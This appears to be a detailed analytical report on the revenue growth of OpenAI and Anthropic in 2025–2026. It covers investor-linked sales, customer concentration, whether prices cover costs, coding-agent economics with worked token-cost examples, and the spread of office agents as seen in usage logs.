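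When an investor is also a customer, its payments add to the developer's revenue. OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which leaked in June 2026, show revenue of $13.07 billion, in line with the estimate from its run rates. *OpenAI财务数据* (杨, 2026) reports that the Japanese investment group SoftBank, a major OpenAI backer, paid the company $867 million that year and Microsoft paid it $303 million. Together, these payments made up 9% of OpenAI's revenue. Without them, its revenue would still have grown 3.2-fold from its 2024 total of $3.7 billion, compared with 3.5-fold as reported.

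Nine percent is probably too large a discount. SoftBank may have bought some of those services because it had a use for them, and part of Microsoft's payment may be OpenAI's share of sales to other businesses. OpenAI also paid Microsoft far more than Microsoft paid it, $17.2 billion in 2025. It is unclear how much of Anthropic's revenue comes from its investors. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in the company, but the 48% of its revenue that comes through their marketplaces mostly reflects other businesses' purchases of Claude, not the three companies' own use.

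Investment can also raise revenue indirectly, by letting a developer sell its models for less than they cost.

### Dependence on a few buyers and on start-ups

Two customers each supplied 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, together about $1.1 billion. Press reports that year said the company depended on a few makers of coding tools that build Claude into their products. The two customers may well have been such companies, but Dina (2026) notes in *'We must pay Google the difference'* that Reuters did not name them.

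Most of Anthropic's revenue growth in 2025 came from customers other than the two buyers it relies on heavily. Even if we exclude everything those two paid in 2025 but keep whatever they paid in 2024, revenue rose 9-fold. Such reliance still makes revenue fragile, and it means that decisions at a few firms can make the total grow quickly.

Anthropic has since become less dependent on its largest customers. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that the top five supplied about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, roughly the share that two customers had supplied the year before. Those five still averaged about $1.7 billion each. Losing one of them would reduce Anthropic's revenue by about 5%, which would be noticeable in its results but would not undo a year's growth.

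A toolmaker's spending is also weaker evidence of demand if investors fund part of it. Suppose a start-up collects $100 from its users and spends $120 on Claude, covering the difference with venture capital. The users have shown that they will pay $100. The other $20 depends on investors' belief that the start-up will eventually make money, and it could disappear if they stop believing that.

The Information's sample gives a rough idea of how much revenue this could affect. The 32 smaller start-ups had about $9 billion in annual revenue, or about 12% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined total. If they spent all of that on the two developers' models, their users would in effect be paying for it, and only spending above $9 billion would need investors' money. Total spending by start-ups could be higher, because they can spend more than they earn and the sample covers only leading companies.

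Large, established companies are less exposed to this problem because they can pay for AI out of their ordinary income. Half of the companies in the Fortune 500 each pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year. Fried reports that Anthropic accounted for less than 0.1% of these customers' total expenses in the third quarter of 2026. They could continue spending at that level for years, but because it is such a small share of their costs, many may not yet have examined closely whether it is worth the money.

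### Whether prices cover costs

If a developer sells a dollar's worth of computing for 50 cents, high sales show only that customers want it at that price. In 2025, OpenAI had $34 billion in costs and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Anthropic had $12.65 billion in operating expenses and an operating loss of $8.06 billion, up from $2.98 billion in 2024. To break even on the same volume of sales, OpenAI would have needed prices 2.6 times as high, and Anthropic 2.8 times.

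Anthropic's position then improved quickly. The table combines figures from Dina, Franzen and Rijo, and some entries are differences between two periods' figures. Computing costs here include running models for customers and developing new ones.

| Anthropic | Revenue | Computing costs | Computing as share of revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $1.16 billion | $2.33 billion | 200% | −$2.14 billion |
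| Second half of 2025 | $3.42 billion | $5.0 billion | 146% | −$5.9 billion |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73 billion | about $3.4 billion | about 72% | −$1.67 billion |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56 billion | about $5.5 billion | 48% | +$0.97 billion |

Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter as its costs jumped (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the loss to $5 billion spent on short-term computing capacity. Anthropic lost $1.26 billion from operations over the first nine months of 2026, so prices about 4% higher would have covered its costs at the same volume.

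Anthropic's revenue grew fastest in the first two quarters of 2026, just as the gap between its prices and its costs was closing. This is good evidence that subsidies didn't drive its growth that year. If the growth had come from ever larger discounts, losses would have grown along with revenue, as they did in 2025.

The cost of serving customers is lower than total computing costs. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts it at $2.4 billion for the first half of 2026, up 135% from a year earlier. That is about 15% of revenue, down from 88% in the first half of 2025. Kahn also reports $9.7 billion of computing and infrastructure costs for research and development, more than Franzen's $8.95 billion for all computing. The $9.7 billion is probably the whole research and development budget, including salaries, because it would then be consistent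 with total operating expenses of about $17 billion.

OpenAI's prices also covered the cost of serving customers in 2025, but by a thinner margin. It paid Microsoft $6.05 billion toward that cost. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that this was about 81% of the total, which implies a total of about $7.5 billion, or 57% of revenue. The biggest reason for OpenAI's loss was research and development, which cost $19.2 billion. Sales and marketing cost another $5.7 billion.

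How much of this counts as a subsidy depends on whether research is a running cost or a one-time investment. A customer's payment can cover the cost of answering that customer and still contribute too little toward training the model. A developer could in principle stop training new models and sell only its existing ones, but Anthropic would probably lose customers quickly if it did, since over 80% of its third-quarter revenue came from models less than about six months old. For a frontier developer, research is closer to a running cost, and current prices should be judged against costs that include it.

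These company-wide averages can also hide subsidies for particular products. An individual who pays a flat $200 a month and keeps agents running all day may use more computing than the fee covers, while businesses that pay by the token make up the difference. Subscriptions brought in about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue in 2026, so underpriced subscriptions could explain only a limited share of the total. Such subsidies matter more at OpenAI, which relied mainly on ChatGPT subscriptions in mid-2025.

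Net losses are a poor measure of independent demand. Anthropic reported a net loss of $42 billion for 2025 and $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, many times its revenue. Most of these losses came from financing that investors can convert into shares. For example, an investor might lend a company $1 billion in exchange for the right to convert the loan into 1% of the company. If investors' valuation of the company then rises from $100 billion to $900 billion, the investor's claim is worth $9 billion, and accounting rules can require the company to record the $8 billion increase as a loss, even though no cash has left the company.

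Revaluations like this made up about $34 billion of Anthropic's 2025 loss and $72.4 billion of its loss in the first half of 2026. In that half-year, Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion more cash than they used, partly because of the timing of payments. OpenAI recorded a similar revaluation loss of $41.55 billion in 2025. 杨 puts OpenAI's net loss for that year at $38.5 billion and Cape Fear Advisors puts it at $60.4 billion, but both give the same operating loss.

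### How quickly customers can leave

Usage fees made up 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and Kahn reports that many contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. In July 2026 Microsoft was reportedly replacing OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with its own in some products to save money (Wheatley, 2026, *Microsoft is reportedly ditching OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models*).

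Anthropic's own obligations are much harder to get out of. Its commitments to buy or lease computing capacity had reached $895.4 billion by early November, according to Rijo, and many of them require payment whether or not it uses the capacity. If demand weakened, Anthropic would have a strong incentive to cut prices to fill the capacity it was already paying for. Usage might then stay steady for a while even as revenue fell.

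Usage-based pricing doesn't commit customers to future spending, so today's revenue is a poor guarantee of next year's, but it is better evidence of what customers want now. Revenue stops when they stop using the product, whereas a three-year software contract keeps bringing in revenue even if employees stop using the software after a month. This advantage may shrink, because Anthropic has been offering lower token prices to businesses that agree to minimum spending over several years.

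### Inflated usage

Some paid usage is weak evidence of ordinary demand. Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its policies or terms supplied $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Fried reports that some outside experts attribute much of this to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers to a huge number of queries. Those buyers evidently think Claude is worth copying, so their spending is some evidence of its capability, but it doesn't show that businesses have found work for Claude. Anthropic also has reason to cut off such customers when it finds them.

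Employees may also run up usage for its own sake. A company that sets targets for AI use, or ranks its staff by how many tokens they consume, gives them a reason to start agents on pointless tasks. This practice is called "tokenmaxxing," a word the technology news site SiliconANGLE used as a tag on Wheatley's article about Microsoft. The tag doesn't show how common the practice is, and there is no good public estimate of its effect on revenue.

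The closest thing to a figure for spending by employees trying to meet a target is a secondhand story about a client that spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. That would be about 13% of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the second quarter of 2026, a surprisingly large share for one customer's mistake. Even if the story is accurate, the reported cause was a lack of spending limits, not a target.

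Employers pay for every token, so they have good reason to stop this kind of waste. They can easily notice a large bill and respond by setting a budget or moving routine work to a cheaper model. Waste is more likely to last where AI spending is still a tiny part of total costs, as it is at most of Anthropic's largest corporate customers.

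## Product-level evidence on coding agents

Between September 2025 and February 2026, Anthropic published three run rates for its coding agent, Claude Code. These figures include what customers paid for Claude Code but exclude what other makers of coding tools paid to use the same models.

### Claude Code's share of Anthropic's revenue

*Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) dates the first research preview of Claude Code to February 2025. Anthropic opened the product to all customers in May. In a funding announcement that September, Anthropic (2025) put Claude Code's run-rate revenue at more than $500 million. It later announced that this figure had reached $1 billion in November, six months after the full launch.

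The third figure dates from February 12, 2026. ITPro's *Anthropic says $30bn funding round will help ‘fuel’ frontier AI research* quotes the company as saying that the run rate was over $2.5 billion and had more than doubled since the start of the year, so it was no more than about $1.25 billion at New Year. *Anthropic acquires Bun* (Willison, 2025) lists company-wide run rates of $5 billion in August and $7 billion in October.

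| Date | Claude Code | All of Anthropic | Claude Code's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| About August 2025 | over $0.5 billion | $5 billion | about 10% |
| November 2025 | $1 billion | $7 billion to $9 billion | 11 to 14% |
| End of December 2025 | $1 billion to $1.25 billion | about $9 billion | 11 to 14% |
| February 12, 2026 | over $2.5 billion | $14 billion | about 18% |

Anthropic's run rate rose by about $8 billion during 2025. Claude Code accounted for at most $1.25 billion of that, or 16%, and only about 5% of the $23.5 billion that Anthropic and OpenAI together added. Its share of Anthropic's growth was larger in early 2026, when it accounted for at least a quarter of the $5 billion added by February 12.

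Later accounts of the company still use the February figure of $2.5 billion for Claude Code. An analyst interviewed by Morningstar cited it when calling Claude Code "the biggest catalyst" for Anthropic's growth, although the company's total had by then reached $65 billion. Patience also credits Claude Code with much of the growth up to May but gives no newer figure. The published run rates for Claude Code therefore cover only the first $5 billion of the $72 billion that Anthropic added between January and October 2026.

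### Coding revenue outside Claude Code

Programmers also use Claude through other companies' tools, such as the code editor Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot. Claude Code revenue excludes what those companies pay Anthropic.

These sales may have been larger than Claude Code's in 2025. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (QbitAI, 2026) cites a report by The Information that two customers supplied about $1.2 billion of Anthropic's roughly $4 billion run rate at the time, or 30%. Some investors guessed that the two were Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Nobody has confirmed this, but the guess is reasonable because GitHub began adding Claude to Copilot in 2024 and Cursor has said that its higher-priced plan depends on multi-year deals with Anthropic and other developers.

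If Claude Code's run rate rose steadily between the published figures, it earned roughly $0.4 billion in 2025. If the investors were right, and the same two companies were the ones that supplied about $1.1 billion of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, the two amounts together made up about a third of that revenue. This excludes smaller toolmakers and companies that built their own coding agents. If the investors were wrong, outsiders can trace only about 8% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue to coding.

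A survey supports this. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures asked 495 decision-makers at US companies in November 2025 about their spending. It estimated that Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on language models and 54% of what they spent on models for coding. If both estimates are right, coding's share of Anthropic's business sales was about 1.35 times its share of all business spending on language models. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so it has an interest in the result.

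Anthropic's five largest customers each paid it about $1.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to its accounts. Rijo reports that business users who don't write code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average. At $75 a month, each customer would have needed 2.5 million such users to spend that much, and hardly any company has that many employees. The five must therefore have spent mainly on coding agents or on API access for their own products, which may or may not involve coding.

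The Claude Code figure may also include revenue from work that isn't programming. Sacra notes that customers can connect Claude Code to outside tools and use it for analysis and documentation. A subscription can also cover both Claude Code and ordinary chat, and Anthropic doesn't explain in its announcements how it divides the fee between them.

### Codex, Cursor and smaller rivals

OpenAI released its coding agent, Codex, in the spring of 2025. *Anthropic Whales Dominate Usage Ahead of IPO*, a post based partly on data from the cost-tracking firm CostHawk, says that Codex had 5 million weekly users in June 2026. Codex's revenue is hard to estimate from this number because OpenAI includes Codex in ChatGPT subscriptions. These users would bring in $1.2 billion a year if they each paid $20 a month, and $12 billion if they each paid $200. Many of them would presumably have subscribed to ChatGPT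 anyway, so even the lower figure could overstate the revenue Codex added.

Cursor has clearer figures. Its developer, Anysphere, announced a run rate of more than $500 million in June 2025 and more than $1 billion in November, and the same post puts annual revenue above $3 billion by June 2026. Revenue therefore about tripled in seven months, a slower rise than Anthropic's total, which grew about sixfold between November and May. Some of Cursor's revenue goes to Anthropic and OpenAI.

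The post's other data deserve less weight because CostHawk's customers are probably not typical. CostHawk found that Codex had 11% of the usage on the systems it tracks, far behind Claude Code, and that Cursor had almost none. Cursor has $3 billion in revenue, so its usage should be easy to see in a representative sample.

The Decoder reports that Cognition, a smaller company that makes the coding agent Devin, has passed $500 million in annual revenue. The same article says that Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue largely because of its coding tools.

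Public code also provides some evidence of use that doesn't depend on revenue. Converge Digest's *Anthropic lands 30B to scale multi cloud AI infrastructure* reports that Claude Code accounted for about 4% of public commits (saved sets of changes to a program) in February 2026 on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. The measure excludes companies' private code, where most paying customers work, and counts a one-line correction the same as a new feature.

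Coding agents could have accounted for only a limited part of the growth in 2025. Even if all of Anthropic's added revenue that year had come from coding, it would have been only a third of the combined increase at Anthropic and OpenAI. The rest was OpenAI's, and in mid-2025 OpenAI still sold mainly ChatGPT subscriptions. In 2026 Anthropic contributed most of the increase, so coding could have accounted for a much larger share.

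### How a coding agent works

A language model only reads and writes text. To make it an agent, developers connect it to a program that can open files and run commands on a computer. The model writes a request, such as a command to open a file, and the program carries it out and returns the result as text.

Suppose an online shop sometimes refunds the wrong amount of sales tax, and a programmer asks an agent to fix it. A typical session goes like this:

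1. The agent searches the code for the word "refund" and reads the files that contain it.
2. It finds that the refund code uses today's tax rate instead of the rate on the day of the sale, and plans a change.
3. It edits the file.
4. It runs the shop's automated tests, which are small programs that check whether the code gives the right results.
5. One test fails because another part of the shop relied on the old behavior. The agent reads the error message, edits a second file and runs the tests again.
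6. When all the tests pass, it hands the changes to the programmer for review.

Automated tests are a large part of why programmers adopted agents early. An agent can run them to find out within seconds whether an edit worked, without a person having to check it. Few other kinds of office work can be checked as quickly and easily.

This process uses many more tokens than a chat reply, partly because the agent reads long files and error messages. The bigger reason is that the model keeps no memory from one step to the next. At every step, the program has to send it the whole session so far. If the first message has *c* tokens and each step adds *a* more, the total that the model reads over *n* steps is:

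tokens read = *n* × *c* + *a* × *n*(*n* − 1) / 2

For example, a session might start with a 20,000-token message and run for 40 steps, each adding 2,000 tokens, 500 of them written by the model. Over the whole session, the model reads 2.36 million tokens and writes 20,000. For a chat reply, it might read 1,000 tokens and write 500. Doubling the session to 80 steps more than triples the tokens read, to 7.9 million, because each step resends a longer history than the last.

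AI developers usually charge less for text that the model has recently read. At AllMind's list prices for Fable 5.1, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, the 40-step session would cost $24.60 without a discount. But only 98,000 of the input tokens are new, and if the repeated ones cost 90% less, the total drops to $4.24. That is still about 120 times the chat reply's 3.5 cents.

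A customer's bill is the number of tasks, times the tokens per task, times the price per token. If 50 programmers each give the agent 10 tasks a day for 21 working days, the month's bill is:

10,500 tasks × 2.38 million tokens × $1.78 per million tokens ≈ $44,500

The $1.78 is the average price per token after the discount. Basic chat subscriptions for the same 50 people would cost $1,000, less than a fortieth as much. The step and task counts are invented, and real counts vary enormously.

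### Why revenue can grow while prices fall

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In one example, the cost fell much faster than this average. Answering a question on a test of PhD-level science at 75% accuracy cost about 30 cents in January 2025, and the cost fell 750-fold to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months.

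If customers had kept buying the same quality of answer, they would have needed to buy 13 times as many each year for revenue to stay level. But most moved to better models, whose prices fell far more slowly. Anthropic charged $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written for Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Eleven months later, it charged $4 and $20 for Opus 5.5. The price of its current Opus model had fallen by 20%, while the cost of a fixed level of performance would have fallen by about 90% at Epoch AI's rate.

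Lower prices also make new uses worthwhile. A company that wouldn't pay $25 to have an agent check each change to its code may pay $4. According to Rijo, Anthropic stated in its filing that Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. Customers would need to run about two-thirds more tasks for their spending to stay the same, and any increase beyond that would raise revenue. Longer tasks also increase spending. If a customer gives agents three times as many tasks and each uses twice as many tokens, the bill grows to 2.4 times its original size even if the price per token falls by 60%.

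Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes companies' growing alarm about their AI bills in June 2026 and quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling concern about costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far."

Revenue understates how much the use of AI has grown because prices have fallen, but it is hard to say by how much. Multiplying the 4.7-fold growth in the two companies' combined run rate in 2025 by 13 would show that customers got 61 times as much out of AI only if they valued it by the benchmark scores it could reach and had no preference for the newest models. Their willingness to pay much more for new models than for equally good versions of old ones suggests that they do prefer the newest models.

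### Whether Opus 4.5 crossed a threshold

You and Bye suspect that usefulness jumped around Opus 4.5, and they compare this jump with the launch of ChatGPT. OpenAI earned about $28 million in 2022, when its models were still a niche product. ChatGPT and GPT-4 raised its revenue to $1 billion annualized in 2023. Growth then slowed to about threefold in 2024.

A small improvement in a model can plausibly cause a jump like this. Suppose a job takes a programmer 60 minutes by hand. Giving it to an agent and reviewing the result takes 20 minutes, and if the agent fails, the programmer still has to do the job. The agent then saves time on average only if it succeeds on more than a third of such jobs. An agent with a 97% chance of getting each of 40 steps right finishes the job 30% of the time, and the programmer loses an average of 2 minutes per job by using it. At 98% per step, it finishes 45%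 of the time, and the programmer saves an average of 7 minutes. Real agents can often recover from a bad step, and programmers' break-even points differ, so the change across the market would be more gradual.

Anthropic's run rate did speed up after the release, but not immediately.

| Period | Anthropic's run rate | Growth per month | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to August 2025 | $1 billion to $5 billion | 26% | Full launch of Claude Code in May |
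| August to October 2025 | $5 billion to $7 billion | 18% | |
| October to end of December 2025 | $7 billion to $9 billion | about 11% | Opus 4.5 on November 24 |
| January 1 to February 12, 2026 | $9 billion to $14 billion | 37% | Opus 4.6 in early February |
| February 12 to April 6, 2026 | $14 billion to $30 billion | 55% | |

Claude Code followed a similar path. It reached $1 billion in the month Opus 4.5 came out, so nearly all of that growth came from earlier models. It then grew by at most about 25% before the new year and doubled in the next six weeks.

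Christmas may explain part of the delay, because it fell within the four weeks used to calculate the year-end run rate. If the holidays lowered that figure by 10%, growth from year-end to February 12 was about 27% a month instead of 37%, which is still much faster than in the autumn. Companies also need time to test a new model and approve a budget for it, so a lag of several weeks isn't evidence against the threshold explanation.

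The price change is a more serious complication, because Opus 4.5 cost a third as much per token as its predecessor, Opus 4.1. Some customers may have started using it because they could now afford Anthropic's best model, rather than because it could do things that earlier models couldn't. The improvement and the price cut came on the same day, so their effects on revenue can't be separated. Both gave customers more useful work per dollar, but only the improvement would be evidence of a new capability.

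OpenAI's revenue is inconclusive. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Code revenue doubled since Jan. 1* lists the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex alongside Opus 4.6. If a similar model had created similar demand, OpenAI should have grown quickly too, but its run rate rose only from about $20 billion to $25 billion in the first quarter of 2026. However, a ChatGPT subscriber who starts using Codex heavily still pays the same flat fee, so use could have surged without adding much revenue.

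Three other explanations for the acceleration don't need a threshold at all.

Better interfaces could have made agents easier to use. When Anthropic announced the $1 billion run rate, it also announced that it was buying Bun, a set of tools for running JavaScript programs, to make Claude Code faster and more stable. It had already used Bun to build a simpler installer. Weekly users of Claude Code doubled between January 1 and February 12, while revenue slightly more than doubled, so the growth came mainly from new users. A product that is easier to start using could attract new users, but so could a better model, and Anthropic had been using Bun since July without a comparable jump in revenue.

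Microsoft also began selling Claude through its cloud in November 2025, and by February Converge Digest was describing Claude as the only frontier model on all three major clouds. But Anthropic's accounts are strong evidence that wider distribution was not the main cause of the acceleration, because the share of sales that went through cloud companies barely changed between 2025 and the first half of 2026.

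A shortage of computing power could have held sales back until new capacity arrived. Franzen reports that Anthropic had at times wanted more computing power than cloud providers were willing to supply. However, Anthropic's computing costs in the first quarter of 2026 were only about a third above their quarterly average in late 2025, while its revenue more than doubled from the previous quarter. Anthropic may have moved computing power from research to serving customers, but extra capacity increases sales only if people want to buy more. Patience describes large deals with Amazon, Google and SpaceX, but these were still recent in June, too late to explain growth in January.

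Better models at a lower price therefore explain the timing best, and improvements to Claude Code probably helped. It is less clear that there was a single threshold. Growth was faster after Opus 4.6 than after Opus 4.5, which would also fit a series of smaller improvements that each made agents worthwhile for another group of customers.

Growth later in 2026 has more than one plausible explanation. You and Bye expected that growth from coding agents might soon slow, as ChatGPT's had, unless agents crossed further thresholds, such as handling large projects or other office work. Anthropic's growth did slow sharply in August and September. But if that was partly because customers disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, as Mowshowitz thinks, the market for coding agents was not yet close to saturated. The rebound in October supports this explanation, although one month is too short to rule out a longer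 slowdown.

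## Launch and usage records for agents in office work

Companies began selling agents for tasks outside programming in January 2025, but usage logs suggest that these agents spread through ordinary office work mostly in the first half of 2026. When the first ones launched, a common prediction was that 2025 would be the year of the AI agent.

### Browser and research agents in early 2025

The first general agents from the large companies were experiments. In late 2024, Anthropic released an experimental agent, Google gave a few users access to agents built on Gemini 2.0, and Microsoft opened a public preview of its Copilot agents. ITPro's *OpenAI unveils its Operator agent to help users automate tasks* (2025) quotes Sam Altman's prediction that 2025 would be the year "agents will work."

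OpenAI released Operator on January 23, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), the agent used its own browser to look at web pages, click, type and scroll. Only US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, the most expensive individual plan, could try it. Axios' *OpenAI's Operator agent clicks, types and buys for you* (2025) questioned the value of demonstrations such as buying concert tickets and ordering groceries, because people could already do these tasks easily without AI. In July, OpenAI moved Operator into ChatGPT as "agent mode" and said it would close the separate site.

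Deep research followed on February 2, again for Pro subscribers first. It searches the web over many steps and writes a report. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) said the tool would do in tens of minutes what would take a person many hours. Writing reports is closer to office work than buying tickets is, since many people do it for a living.

The Chinese company behind Manus launched its general agent on March 6. *Manus AI launched in China, challenging GPT and DeepSeek* (Cheng, 2025) reports that it went viral and that some people called it "the GPT moment" for agents. In its demonstration, Manus compared job applicants' résumés, searched for property in New York and built a website. But All About Industries' *Cannibalizing AI competitors?* reports that the company initially invited only a limited number of users.

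Attention on social media is weak evidence of whether people could use these agents for work. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) tested volunteers on tasks with Operator and Manus. Most participants praised the results, even when the agents failed, but many didn't know what the agents could do, how much detail to give them or what to do while the agents worked. None had used an agent before, so some of the praise may have been for the novelty.

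### Spreadsheet tools and general office agents

Agents reached the programs that office workers use every day in the autumn of 2025.

| Launch | Product | What it does | Who could use it at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 29, 2025 | Agent Mode in Microsoft Excel and Word | Builds and edits workbooks and documents in several steps | Home subscribers, and companies in a preview program |
| October 27, 2025 | Claude for Excel | Reads, edits and creates workbooks from a sidebar | About 1,000 testers |
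| January 2026 | Claude Cowork | Reads, changes and creates files on the user's computer | Subscribers paying $100 or $200 a month |

Microsoft (2025) promoted Agent Mode as "vibe working," after "vibe coding," in which a person describes a program to an AI and lets it write the code. Thurrott's *Microsoft is Bringing “Vibe Working” to Office Apps* reports that Agent Mode worked only in the web versions of the programs, and that Excel users had to install an add-in. By February 2026, Microsoft listed the Excel version as generally available on the web, Windows and Mac, even to subscribers who didn't pay for its Copilot assistant.

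*Claude expands financial services capabilities with Excel add-in* (2025) gives the launch date for Claude for Excel. Anthropic's *Advancing Claude for Financial Services* describes the add-in as a tool for tasks such as valuing a company from its expected future cash flows.

Anthropic described Claude Cowork, a broader product, as "Claude Code for the rest of your work" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent*). The company had noticed that people with no programming background were using Claude Code to organize folders, remove duplicate files and write spreadsheet formulas, while others found its text-only command window intimidating. Cowork gave both groups similar abilities in an ordinary chat window. Anthropic later opened it to all Claude users, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that it reached the web and mobile phones in July.

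### A spreadsheet task from start to finish

Suppose a manager at a retailer asks an agent to forecast sales for 2026. The workbook has three sheets of monthly sales, for the northern shops, the southern shops and the website. The agent reads them and finds that rows 2 to 13 cover 2024 and rows 14 to 25 cover 2025. It decides to assume that each part of the business will grow as fast as it did last year:

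2026 forecast = 2025 sales × (2025 sales / 2024 sales)

It then adds a new sheet and writes formulas there. For example, =SUM(Online!B14:B25) adds up the website's sales for 2025. The results, in millions of dollars, are:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth | 2026 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern shops | 4.00 | 4.40 | 10% | 4.84 |
| Southern shops | 3.00 | 3.15 | 5% | 3.31 |
| Website | 2.00 | 2.60 | 30% | 3.38 |
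| Total | 9.00 | 10.15 | 13% | 11.53 |

Finally, the agent checks that no cell shows an error message and that the three forecasts add up to the total. It reports to the manager that sales should reach $11.53 million.

Suppose the agent typed B24 instead of B25 and left out December, when the website sold $0.35 million. The website's 2025 sales appear to be $2.25 million and its growth 12.5%, which gives a forecast of $2.53 million. The total forecast drops to $10.68 million, about 7% too low. Leaving out 13% of the website's 2025 sales cuts its forecast by 25% because the forecast uses those sales twice, as the starting point and to calculate growth.

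Both of the agent's checks still pass, since every cell contains a number and the three forecasts still add up. To catch the mistake, someone would have to compare the 2025 total of $9.80 million with the $10.15 million in the company's accounts.

A bad assumption is even harder to find. Suppose all the formulas are right, but $0.3 million of the website's 2025 sales came from one customer who won't order again. Without that customer, website sales grew by 15%, and the same method gives a total forecast of $10.79 million. Here the totals match the accounts, so only someone who knows about the customer can see that $11.53 million is too high.

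A programmer can write a test that checks a refund because the correct amount is known in advance. Nobody knows next year's sales, so a test can check a forecast's arithmetic but not whether the forecast is right. When the actual figures arrive, a 7% miss looks like ordinary forecasting error, and a manager may never look for a faulty formula.

*The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a test of agents that work through a web browser, includes an example of such mistakes in a spreadsheet made by the best performer, Perplexity's Comet. The spreadsheet has incorrect and misplaced formulas, inconsistent tables and faulty charts. This single example doesn't show how often agents make these errors.

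According to TechRadar, Claude for Excel explains each action and shows which cells it used. These records would make the missing December easier to spot, but somebody still has to read them. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) found that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their agents produce. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents, which takes up some of the time the agents save.

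### What chatbot logs show

Many people used AI for office work before they had agents for it. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) studied about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. David Deming, one of the researchers, writes on his blog, forklightning, that they had GPT-5 label the messages by topic and purpose.

Only 4.2% of ChatGPT messages were about programming. Gizmodo reports that writing was the most common use at work, making up 40% of work-related messages in June 2025. But about two-thirds of all writing requests were to edit, translate or otherwise change text that the user supplied, according to a passage quoted by National Review. People were mostly getting help with their own documents instead of handing over whole projects. Non-work messages also rose from 53% to more than 70% of the total.

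Anthropic has published similar data several times in its Economic Index, which uses a model to match conversations with a standard list of tasks in US occupations. Its "directive" category covers conversations in which the user hands Claude a whole task with little back-and-forth. In the table, the 36% for August 2025 comes from eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* (2025), and the other figures come from the January and March 2026 editions of Anthropic's index.

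| Data from | Coding, share of Claude chats | Coding, share of API traffic | Whole tasks, share of Claude chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | | | 27% |
| March 2025 | 40% | | |
| August 2025 | 36% | 44% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 34% | 46% | 32% |
| February 2026 | 35% | about 50% | |

The February figures are rougher than the rest. Anthropic reports only that the API share rose 14% since August, which implies a share of about 50%. It also says coding's share of Claude chats fell 18% over the same period, which would put it at about 30%, not 35%.

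Coding was moving from chat to Claude Code, which the Index counts as API traffic. Businesses were also using the API for more office work. Office and administrative tasks, such as handling email, processing documents and scheduling, rose from 10% of API traffic in August 2025 to 13% in November. By February, the share of traffic for automated sales work, such as researching potential customers and drafting emails to them, had at least doubled. Some of this work doesn't need an agent, because a program can send Claude one email at a time to sort.

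The share of Claude chats in which people handed over a whole task rose by 12 percentage points in the first eight months of 2025, then fell by more than half that amount over the next three months. Anthropic concluded that the August figure had overstated the trend. Each sample covered only seven days, and new features for creating files and remembering earlier conversations may have encouraged people to work more closely with Claude.

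These percentages are also a poor guide to overall delegation, because people who want to hand over a task can use an agent instead. The June 2026 edition (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users delegated more in Claude Code than in chat or Cowork. When people wrote a blog post or article in chat or Cowork, the median conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, the median session had a single instruction from the user. On a five-point scale of how many decisions users left to Claude, Claude Code sessions averaged 0.37 points higher than chat and Cowork, and about two-thirds of the gap came from people delegating more of the same kinds of tasks.

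That edition no longer relied on seven-day samples and combined chat and Cowork, so its figures for what Claude produced aren't directly comparable with earlier ones. Documents and reports were the main product of 20% of work conversations, ahead of explanations (9%) and email drafts (7%).

### What agent logs show

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people from October 2025 to April 2026. The share of sessions spent writing documents or analyzing data rose from about 10% to 20%, while the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. Outside software jobs, the fastest-growing groups of users were in management, sales and law. Anthropic inferred people's occupations from clues such as file names and vocabulary, and could do so in only about 70% of sessions.

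Cowork's users do much less programming. Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026) sorts 1.2 million sessions from more than 600,000 organizations into 20 kinds of work. The sessions took place from May 11 to 31, 2026.

| Kind of work | Share of Cowork sessions |
|---|---|
| Business processes and operations | 33.4% |
| Writing and other content | 16.4% |
| Software development | 8.7% |
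| Running software and infrastructure | 7.0% |
| Research | 6.4% |
| Data analysis | 5.8% |
| Document processing | 4.1% |
| Sales | 4.0% |

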